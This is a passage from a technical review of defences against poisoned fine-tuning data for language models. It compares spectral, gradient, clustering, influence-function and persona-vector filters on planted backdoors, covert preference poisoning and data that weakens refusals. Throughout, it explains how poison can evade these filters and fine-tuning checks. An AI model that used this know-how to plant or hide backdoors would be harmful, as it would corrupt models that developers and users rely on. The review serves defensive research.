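Zhao and colleagues also tried to defeat their filter by padding the prompts and keeping more of the correct answer before the planted words, but recall stayed at 100%. However, all the poisoned responses still ended with the link, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could evade the filter by choosing examples with low entropy.

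### Precision when the poison is rare

On WebQA, GradSentry removed all 340 poisoned examples and about 270 of the 3,061 clean ones, a false-positive rate of nearly 9%. Its precision was therefore about 56%, and its F1 score averaged about 71%. Losing these clean examples did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on clean questions.

If 0.1% of the dataset were poisoned, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%. The filter would flag three or four poisoned examples along with about 300 clean ones. Zhao and colleagues did not test a ratio that low, but they ran the filter on datasets with no poison, which shows how many clean examples it flags when there is little or no poison to find. The last two columns of the table use the false-positive rates from those runs and assume that recall stays at 100%.

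| Dataset | Precision at 10% poison | Clean examples flagged without poison | Projected precision at 1% poison | Projected precision at 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 56% | 10.64% | 9% | 1% |
| NQ | 95% | 0.58% | 64% | 15% |
| CoQA | 99% | 0.06% | 94% | 63% |
| FreebaseQA | more than 99% | 0.06% | 94% | 63% |

Zhao and colleagues tested poison ratios down to 1%, so the projection can be compared with measurements only down to that level. For ratios up to 5%, they report only an average across all datasets and attacks, with an F1 score of 82.4% and a recall of 100%. This is in the expected range, since the projected rates give an average F1 of 72% at 1% poison and 86% at 5%. At 0.1%, the projected average would be about 45%. Projected performance differs greatly between datasets. For CoQA and FreebaseQA, the filter would still be quite precise at 0.1%, although the false-positive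 rate of 0.06% is very uncertain because it comes from three examples in each dataset.

Clustering methods have more trouble with clean data because they must assign some examples to a second cluster. GraCeFul discarded nearly half of the clean WebQA examples and a fifth on average over the four datasets. GradSentry discarded less than 3% on average, but its threshold is a weakness. The best value ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 depending on the language model, and a few poisoned examples are unlikely to produce a second peak that the filter could use to set it.

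### Spectral signatures on program code

Spectral signatures have had mixed success on code models. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to summarise Python functions. The attacker inserted useless code or renamed variables as a trigger and replaced the summary with a fixed sentence claiming the function was safe. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

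They then varied the filter's settings. The filter can add up an example's squared distances along the top k eigenvectors instead of using only the top one. They tried values of k from 1 to 50, removed either 10% or 15% of the data, and measured how often the attack succeeded after retraining. With three kinds of trigger and three contamination fractions, this made 252 experiments.

At 1% poison, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used one to three eigenvectors, and only 11% when it used ten or more. This may be because a rare group adds little to the covariance, so its direction ranks well below those of ordinary differences between programs and appears only among the top ten or fifty. At 5% and 10% poison, filtering with fewer eigenvectors worked slightly better on average, but the differences were well within the margins of error.

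Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78% to 67%. When only 1% of the data is poisoned, at least nine in ten of the examples removed at either threshold must be clean. The choice of settings could also determine whether the defence worked. With one type of trigger at 5% poison, the usual settings left the attack fully effective, while the best settings reduced its success rate to 4%. A developer wouldn't know which settings were best without knowing the attack.

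Recall predicted the defence's success poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31 across all the experiments, compared with 0.76 for the share of clean examples in the remaining data. A filter with 90% recall leaves about 1% poison in a dataset that began with 10%, which was enough for a successful attack, but only about 0.1% in a dataset that began with 1%.

Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poison. Increasing k from 10 to 50 halved the success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. For the simplest kind, which inserts the same code every time, the success rate stayed at 100%, although less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been very few test cases. Evidently, a spectral filter may not remove enough of the poison even when the trigger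 and output are fixed.

### Clusters and outliers

An outlier lies far from most of the data, whereas the points in a cluster lie close to one another, wherever the cluster is. A single bizarre response is an outlier that belongs to no cluster, while three hundred copies of an ordinary sentence form a cluster but aren't outliers. Papers on filtering often use the two ideas interchangeably, but filtering methods rely on them to different degrees.

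| Method | What it examines | What reveals the harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and SPECTRE | Representations | A shift in a direction that many of them share |
| Activation clustering | Representations | A separate, usually small cluster |
| Response clustering | Words of the response | Disagreement with a reference model, then a tight cluster |
| GraCeFul | Gradients | The smaller of two clusters |
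| GradSentry | Gradients | A high score for each example on its own |

Spectral methods fall between the two. They score each example individually, as an outlier detector does, but they can find the direction to score along only if enough examples are shifted the same way. GradSentry is the only one of these filters that could in principle catch a single poisoned example, provided the developer already had a good threshold.

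In the successful experiments, the attacker planted many examples, typically between 1% and 10% of the data, and nearly all of them taught one fixed output, such as a wrong label, a rude sentence or a link. In a classifier, this makes the trigger a strong feature of the representation. In a language model, the poisoned responses share the same words and their gradients share a pattern. In the question-answering experiments, a developer could have found the poison by counting repeated phrases, since the same invitation to click a link appeared in one response out of ten. The results are good evidence that filters can catch crude, repetitive poison, but much weaker evidence that they can catch harmful examples with varied responses.

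Repetition isn't always a sign of harm. A fine-tuning set may contain thousands of similarly worded refusals, which can form a small, tight cluster with a shared gradient pattern. A filter that discards the smaller cluster, or keeps only the most scattered one, could remove these refusals along with the poison. The developer should therefore read a sample from each cluster before deleting any.

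## Harmful data that does not look unusual

The filters described so far caught poison that repeated a link, a sentence or a wrong label. An attacker can avoid such repetition, and accidentally harmful data may not contain any. If harmful examples have nearly the same distribution as clean ones in the space a filter inspects, no algorithm can separate them there. This is the most serious objection to the third premise.

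### A limit on every filter

Let P be the distribution of clean examples in some space, such as a model's representations, and let Q be the distribution of harmful ones. A filter flags every example that falls in some region A of the space, so its false-positive rate is P(A) and its recall is Q(A). These two probabilities can't differ by more than t, the total variation distance between P and Q, and therefore

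recall ≤ false-positive rate + t.

Suppose that both distributions are normal and their means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes t about 0.1. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% then has a recall of at most 1% + t, or about 11%. The best filter for these two distributions catches only about 2% of the harmful examples at that false-positive rate. If 1% of the dataset is harmful, about 98% of the examples this filter flags are clean.

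Studying the whole dataset first doesn't get around the limit, as long as the harmful examples are independent draws from Q. The other examples can help the filter choose a good region, but no region beats the bound. (Copies of one ordinary sentence are still easy to catch, because Q then puts all its probability on that sentence and t is close to 1.)

The limit applies separately to each way of representing the text. An encoder gives each text a single representation but can give different texts the same one, so encoding can reduce the distance between P and Q but cannot increase it. A filter that fails on one kind of representation might succeed on another, or on the words themselves.

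The same reasoning also limits the attacker. Suppose a dataset under Huber contamination contains k harmful examples on average, and let t now be the distance between the distributions of clean and harmful examples as complete texts. The distributions of contaminated and clean datasets are then at most kt apart. Training turns a dataset into a model, so the harmful examples can raise the probability that the model has the planted behaviour by at most kt. If an attack always succeeds with ten examples and the behaviour never occurs without them, t must be at least 0.1. With 50,000 examples, t could be as small as 0.00002, and at that distance no filter would have a recall noticeably above its false-positive rate.

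A few poisoned examples must therefore differ appreciably from clean text to do harm, although a particular encoder may not capture the difference. If there are very many poisoned examples, each can be almost identical to clean text, because training adds up the small differences while a filter has to judge each example separately. A test of the whole dataset, such as higher criticism, can also add up these differences.

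### Backdoors and natural features

The bound is the best case for the developer, who would need to know P and Q to choose the best region. In practice the developer has one unlabelled dataset. Even if it splits cleanly into two groups, the developer can't tell from the split which group is harmful, or whether either is.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) develop this objection for image classifiers. They argue that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to classify a picture as a cat if it contained a hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic, since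 some cats do wear hats in photographs.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. A classifier trained on the original ImageNet tends to answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. By most definitions the ball is a backdoor trigger, even though nobody altered the training data to create it.

Poisoned data can look the same as honest data, as with the earlier group of values that could be either poison or a rare task. If 1% of the cats in a dataset wear hats, a filter has to treat those images the same way whether they came from honest photographers or an attacker. Robust statistics avoids this problem only by making assumptions about the clean distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that there is hardly any formal description of image data to support such assumptions, and the same is true of instructions and responses.

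Every defence must then rely on some assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions in earlier work, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's representations | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that doesn't separate |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | The trigger is a large, natural-looking object, such as a hat |
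| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels and teach something useful too |
| Features that occur in many examples are enough for good performance | The task depends on features that occur in only a few |

The first assumption underlies spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more such example. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Their filter removes the examples that contain the strongest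 feature, and it worked against various standard attacks on images.

This assumption is awkward for a fine-tuning set because harmless data can also contain strong features. Their example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, because one more picture of it helps a classifier a great deal. A small harmless task, such as Olmo 3's 290 identity prompts, could be strong for the same reason.

Who planted a feature matters less to a developer than it may seem, because a classifier that mistakes hats for cats is faulty whether or not an attacker is responsible. But the developer still has to decide which features are unwanted. Ten poems that mention Guatemala could come from an attacker or from a contributor who lives there, and a filter cannot determine from the poems alone whether a model should learn from them.

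### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on poisoned data that looks harmless. The examples are ordinary instructions with short answers, and a model fine-tuned on them becomes fond of a chosen person, country or religion. The targets in the main experiments were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The attack success rate is the share of answers that name the target when the model is asked roughly fifty variants of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion.

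One filter looked for words that were unusually frequent in the suspect data. Another used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to review the examples. Each had a basic version, for a developer who doesn't know about the attack, and an "oracle" version with information that no real developer would have. The oracle version of the word filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle version of the language model filter had a description of the attack and its target.

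Recall never exceeded 6%. The word filters caught between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples, the basic judge between 0.1% and 1.2%, and the oracle judge between 1.4% and 5.8%. These figures are no better than chance. On a clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so the basic judge flagged clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones.

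Both filters caught every poisoned example in two older kinds of attack, one with a planted trigger word and one that gave the model the persona of Hitler. In a third, which used the names of Israeli dishes, the judge again caught every example, but the word filter caught none.

In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) had already found a limit on checks that judge examples one at a time. They used data that looked harmless to get harmful behaviour past OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two attacks of this kind. A judge given a full description of the scheme caught every attack example without flagging any clean ones, but only a judge that knew the pattern could tell the two apart. On the Phantom Transfer data, giving the judge a description of the attack hardly helped.

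Draganov and colleagues also tried four filters that work on representations: spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and isolation forest. Isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that soon end up alone as outliers. The table gives the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, after each filter. The control removed 10% of the examples at random.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
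|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |

Each figure is based on only about fifty questions, so chance can move a result by seven points or more. Activation clustering did slightly better than the control on all four targets, by ten points on average, but no filter came close to stopping the attack.

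These results are weaker evidence against spectral filters than they appear. In the main tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the first premise, that the bad examples are a small fraction, was false, and the filters had no deviant minority to find. Whatever remained after filtering was also entirely poison, so the success rate could fall only if the filter happened to remove the most potent examples or left too few to train on. Draganov and colleagues also tested a version with a trigger, which survived the oracle judge, but half of its examples were poisoned, still far more than a small fraction.

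Another reason for caution is that the language-model experiment took its representations from a general sentence encoder, a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Tran and colleagues took theirs from a network trained on the poisoned data. The experiment therefore does not show whether the poison would be visible in the representations or gradients of the fine-tuned model.

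The results of the word filters and the judges are more informative, because those methods can assess an example even if all the others are bad. The difference between poisoned and clean text is small but probably not zero. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on poisoned examples to sort texts into five classes, one for clean data and one for each of the four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every text it didn't classify as clean stopped the attack for Stalin, but the success rates for the other three targets were still 34% to 56%.

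Paraphrasing every answer with another model reduced the success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini to 22–32% for three of the targets but did not help for the United Kingdom. The effect therefore depends only partly on the exact wording.

The problem was easier to detect in the trained model than in the data. When Draganov and colleagues put direct questions to a model trained on the pro-Reagan examples, a judge found something wrong every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. We would expect this if training adds up many tiny differences. Direct questions worked much less well when the behaviour had a trigger.

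### Filters and small amounts of poison

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on a mix of 5,040 benign examples and 100 poisoned ones that make a model leak other contributors' questions. Of nine ways of applying the detectors, five caught none of the poisoned examples and the best caught 39%. That was far above chance, since the detectors flagged only 2% of the data, but it would still leave about 60 poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, 50 were enough to triple the leakage for some models.

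The other experiment tested the idea that poisoned examples are harder to learn than clean ones and so keep a high loss during training. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, paired ordinary questions about certain groups of people with ordinary refusals, so that only the pairing was harmful. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about what discarding half at random would remove. They suggest that the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training, which made refusals easy to learn even for harmless questions.

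### Unusual examples without an attacker

An outlier filter also assumes that unusual examples are more likely to be harmful. Research on safety training tests this assumption. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but further fine-tuning can make the models refuse less reliably, even if the new data contain nothing objectionable.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether outliers are responsible. They scored each example in Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets, by the squared length of its gradient. Multiplied by the step size, this score is roughly how much one training step on an example lowers the model's loss on that example. The highest-scoring examples mostly had very short answers, so they adjusted the score for length. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat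 on the 100 highest-scoring examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 rate its replies to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

The average rating was 1.18 before fine-tuning. After training on 100 random examples, it was 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly. Training on the outliers raised it to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, about the same as the 3.55 that openly harmful examples produced. Toxicity detectors flagged far fewer of the outliers than of the openly harmful examples. These outliers are harmful by the definition used here, though nobody wrote them with bad intentions.

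Outlier filters might remove such examples, but later work found that ordinary examples can do similar damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca. Training on random examples raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 6% to 76%, and training on the examples that Guan and colleagues' method ranked lowest raised it to 67%. Two versions of the model with extra safety training had refused every harmful request before, but complied with 62% and 71% after training on the lowest-ranked examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that outliers are sufficient but not necessary to break safety training.

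In this experiment there was no bad minority to remove. The harm also depended on the training method as much as on the data. When Guo and colleagues trained a small LoRA add-on instead of all the model's parameters, 100 random examples left the compliance rate at only 2%. Differences in models and settings may also explain why random examples were harmless in the earlier study. (The rest of the dataset can change an example's effect too.)

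A broader comparison suggests that the outlier score predicts damage poorly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in both datasets by Guan and colleagues' length-adjusted score and formed five groups of 1,000, from the most unusual to the least. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The table gives the results for the most and least unusual groups.

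| Model | Dolly, most unusual | Dolly, least unusual | Alpaca, most unusual | Alpaca, least unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 21% | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23% | 28% | 77% | 39% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The most unusual examples did more damage in three cases and less in the other three. The damage did not fall steadily from the first group to the fifth in any of the six. This is consistent with the finding of Guan and colleagues, who used only the 100 most extreme examples, because those may be dangerous even if the ranking as a whole predicts very little. However, a developer who removed the most unusual thousand examples from Alpaca before training Qwen3-8B would have discarded some of the safest data.

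An outlier score measures how rare an example is in a particular space, compared with a particular dataset. An example may be rare because of its topic, format or length. The unadjusted gradient score favoured very short answers, while GradSentry's entropy score probably favours long ones, so the two filters could give different results for the same harmless example. Outlier scores track harm when the harm makes examples rare, as a planted link does. They don't measure the direction in which an example pushes the model, and two examples with equally long gradients can push it in opposite directions.

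The direction of a training example's gradient can reveal a connection to harmful behavior that is not visible in the example's text. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the training programs with those of the models' harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. In one model, a randomly chosen insecure program was closer to the harmful replies than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the other, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This comparison required examples of the harm, which an outlier filter is supposed to work without.

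## Filters that use knowledge of the harm or a trusted sample

A developer often has information beyond the suspect dataset. They may be able to describe a behaviour they want to avoid, or they may have a few carefully checked examples. Either kind of information lets them separate examples that they could not separate using the dataset alone.

### When most of the data may be bad

A robust estimate of the mean needs a majority of clean data. If half of the examples are bad, they can be a shifted copy of the clean half, and nothing in the data shows which half is the original. Bad examples can make up half of one small task even if they are a tiny fraction of the whole dataset.

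Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that the developer can narrow down the answer even when well under half of the examples are clean. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In semi-verified learning, the developer also has a few trusted examples from the clean distribution and uses them to choose from the list.

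For example, take 3,000 points on a sheet of paper, in three round clusters of 1,000 with variance 1 in every direction. Their centres are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Only one cluster is clean, so α is one third, and the algorithm returns all three centres. The developer has five trusted examples, which lie at

(9.2, 0.5), (10.8, −0.7), (10.1, 1.3), (11.0, −0.4) and (9.4, 0.3).

Their mean is (10.1, 0.2). This is 0.2 units from the second centre, 10.1 from the first and 14.1 from the third, so the developer chooses the second.

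In 4,096 dimensions, the mean of five trusted points would typically be about 29 units from the true centre, too far to be useful as an estimate. But it can still be used to choose between two candidates 10 units apart, because only its position along the line between them matters. The sampling error along that line is typically about 0.45 units, and it would have to exceed 5 to change the choice. If the candidates were only 1 unit apart, using five points would lead to the wrong choice about 13% of the time. For well-separated candidates, the number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

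The list can be short because each candidate must account for a cluster containing at least a fraction α of the data. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each cluster lies in a region where no other candidate fits better. Each region then holds at least α/2 of the data, so the list has at most 2/α candidates.

If the variance of the clean data is at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' algorithm returns about 1/α candidates, the best of which has an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α). With α = 10% and σ = 1, this is about 5.5, ignoring a constant factor. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that for normal data, a longer list can reduce the error to any chosen value a. The list then needs about exp(log²(1/α)/a²) candidates, again ignoring constants. With α = 25% and a = 0.5, that is about 2,200 candidates,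 and about 30 trusted points would be enough to choose one. Estimating the mean from trusted points alone would take about 16,000 in 4,096 dimensions. However, the number of untrusted examples their algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. By the same rough calculation, it would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰ here, so the method isn't practical.

Charikar and colleagues' results also cover training, but only for convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. They describe their bound as essentially vacuous even for a simple linear classifier, because a classifier that always guesses fifty-fifty also satisfies it.

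### Influence functions

A developer who can name an unwanted behaviour can look for the training examples that cause it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the effect of removing each example by applying Hampel's idea to the parameters of a trained model.

Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss on the training data, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that average loss. Now give one example z a little extra weight w. The total gradient must still be zero at the new minimum, so to a first approximation

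H · (change in θ) + w∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where L is the loss on a single example. The parameters therefore move by −wH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). If φ(θ) is a measure of the behaviour, the influence of z on it is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Removing one of n examples corresponds to w = −1/n. If φ is the model's loss on samples of harmful text, a training example with a strongly negative influence makes that text more likely.

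For a model with seven billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller matrices, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. A further step corrects the eigenvalues, and a small added constant keeps the inverse stable. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a unique minimum, which isn't true of language models.

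*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) presents a detector built on these scores. The detector computes each training example's average influence on 100 test prompts, adds words that reverse the prompts' sentiment, and computes the influence again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, so the detector flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps the same sign.

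Li tested the detector on a small T5 model and 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of the examples, Li had replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive. The detector flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned. Its recall was 2.3%, its precision 3.5% and its false-positive rate 1.3%. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 13 poisoned examples. Li reports that removing the flagged examples undid the attack, but the attack had raised the share of positive answers across the test tasks only from 62% to 64%.

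A second test used GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, and a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. Li poisoned 1% of the problems with the answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the detector's top ten examples were poisoned, and its top 100 included 15, or about 20% of all the poisoned examples. After Li removed those 100 and retrained the model, the planted answer disappeared. This is surprising because about 60 poisoned examples remained in the data, and a comparison with removing 100 random examples would make the result easier to interpret.

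Li's claim that the detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack is doubtful for the sentiment test. Li chose the 100 test prompts with the highest density of trigger words, which a developer could do only after seeing the trigger. The mathematics test supports the claim better because it used ordinary prompts. The developer still has to find wording that reverses the influence scores, however, and "Do NOT calculate" did not reverse them for the mathematics problems.

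### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer a cheaper way to score examples. A persona vector v is a direction in a model's representations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score of a training example with prompt x and response y is its projection difference,

vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

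where y′ is the response that the model itself gives to x before fine-tuning, and a(x, y) is the model's average representation of a response. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from a response it would have given anyway. If the recorded response has the value 3 along v and the model's own response has 2.8, the score is only 0.2.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) showed that this score roughly approximates an influence function. The derivation takes φ to be the value of the representation along v and replaces H with the identity matrix. The paper compared the projection difference with two variants: concept influence, which keeps an EK-FAC estimate of H, and the vector filter, which is even simpler because it omits the model's own response.

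Kowal and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets. Half of the examples in these datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. They named the traits in advance, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and asked a language model to rate the traits from 0 to 100. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence worked best on all four datasets. The scores that were faster to compute worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but they became unreliable on the faulty arithmetic. At the measured speeds, scoring the nine million examples in the Amazon set would take about 6 days with the vector filter, 15 with the projection difference and 122 with concept influence.

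Another experiment used OASST1, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. When Kowal and colleagues trained on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, malice was 0.8 and instruction-following was still 67. The filter discarded about 95% of the clean examples, evidently without much loss on this test. But malice also tended to increase with the amount of training data, so part of the drop in malice may come from using less data.

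*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar score to harmless-looking instructions that weaken a model's refusals. The score uses a direction that represents compliance, and it saves time by using the representation of the prompt's last token instead of the model's response. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved their safety. Outlier scores had predicted this kind of damage poorly.

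Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), reports the most realistic test, because nobody had planted the harm. After preference training, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference between the new and old responses to 150 such requests to get a direction. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this direction.

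Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%, which suggests that many labels were reversed. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the data, and leaving out the four worst reduced the harm by 84%. Once the direction was available, scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. Nobody knows how many of the 378,000 pairs were harmful, so recall and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from these results.

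### The same filters on planted and ordinary behaviour

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared several of these filters on data with known labels. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful more broadly. Each filter removed the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

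| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 71% | 29% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 3% | 0% |

The probe is a direction in the model's representations that separates synthetic responses with and without the behaviour. The activation method uses the change in the model's representations during fine-tuning. It had a slightly lower recall than the influence function but left half as many misaligned answers, so it must have removed more of the examples that contributed most to the misalignment. The judge did best because risky financial advice is easy to recognise, unlike the Phantom Transfer data.

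The filters did much worse on ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviors, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviors, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the only behavior the filters reliably removed. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still used them after the filters had removed 10% of the data. Most of the behaviors also appeared, some more weakly, in models trained only on programming or reasoning problems.

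Rosser and Lee suggest that the habits belonged to an assistant persona the model had already learned, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring it out. In related work, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that control emergent misalignment and traced them to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. If the cause lies partly in pretraining, a filter for fine-tuning data can't remove all of it.

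A developer may not be able to reuse one model's influence scores for another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores identified examples that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment, but the most influential examples differed between models. Scoring examples by their wrongness and assertiveness worked less well.

### Behaviours that nobody has named

A developer must choose a behaviour before calculating any of these scores. If the chosen trait is malice, a poem about Guatemala will score about the same as any other poem. This seriously limits a filter meant to catch unexpected harm. Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, may reduce the problem by listing what a dataset is likely to teach.

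Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For every preference pair, the method calculates how much more active each feature is in the preferred response than in the rejected one. It then groups similar prompts and similar features and computes

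Δ = average difference within a group of prompts − average difference in the other prompts.

If Δ is large for refusal features on requests for harmless advice, the model will probably learn to refuse too often. A second version starts from a concept in the responses and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward it.

Bhalla and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3. The version that starts from response concepts predicted 90% of the variation in how features changed during preference training, compared with 58% for the one that starts from prompts. They attribute the weaker result partly to small prompt groups, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

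The analysis uncovered pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer such requests. The analysis also revealed a tendency to flatter users who asked about speculative physics and to invent links to support services. Nobody had to name these behaviours beforehand, although a person still had to read the list and decide which were harmful. Removing the behaviours was harder, and among four tied to particular kinds of prompt, the best intervention had a statistically reliable effect only on the invented links.

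In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted known traits in 5% of the fine-tuning data. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the poisoned model did in half of its answers to benchmark questions. Removing individual tokens associated with the trait worked for goblins but worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure recall for whole examples.

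A developer can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Xiao and Aranguri grouped random test prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their difference vectors. One group showed growing compliance with harmful requests, but Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this would have led them to the specific problem with format instructions. Kowal and colleagues located the training examples behind a backdoor with an average precision of about 0.95, without using the trigger or the planted response. But the model had only 33 million parameters, and the method needed clean data for comparison. Both approaches require the developer to train on the harmful data first.

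A list of named failures may cover some unnamed ones, because failures often appear together. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning would increase any of 16 failures, including deception and sycophancy. Their system's most useful signal was how strongly the data pushed a model towards the failure that the data favoured most, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that later appeared. Given one case in which a failure increased and one in which it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Removing the examples it flagged in UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, usually improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. However, a planted preference for a country's name would probably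 not affect any of the 16 scores.

### What a trusted sample can miss

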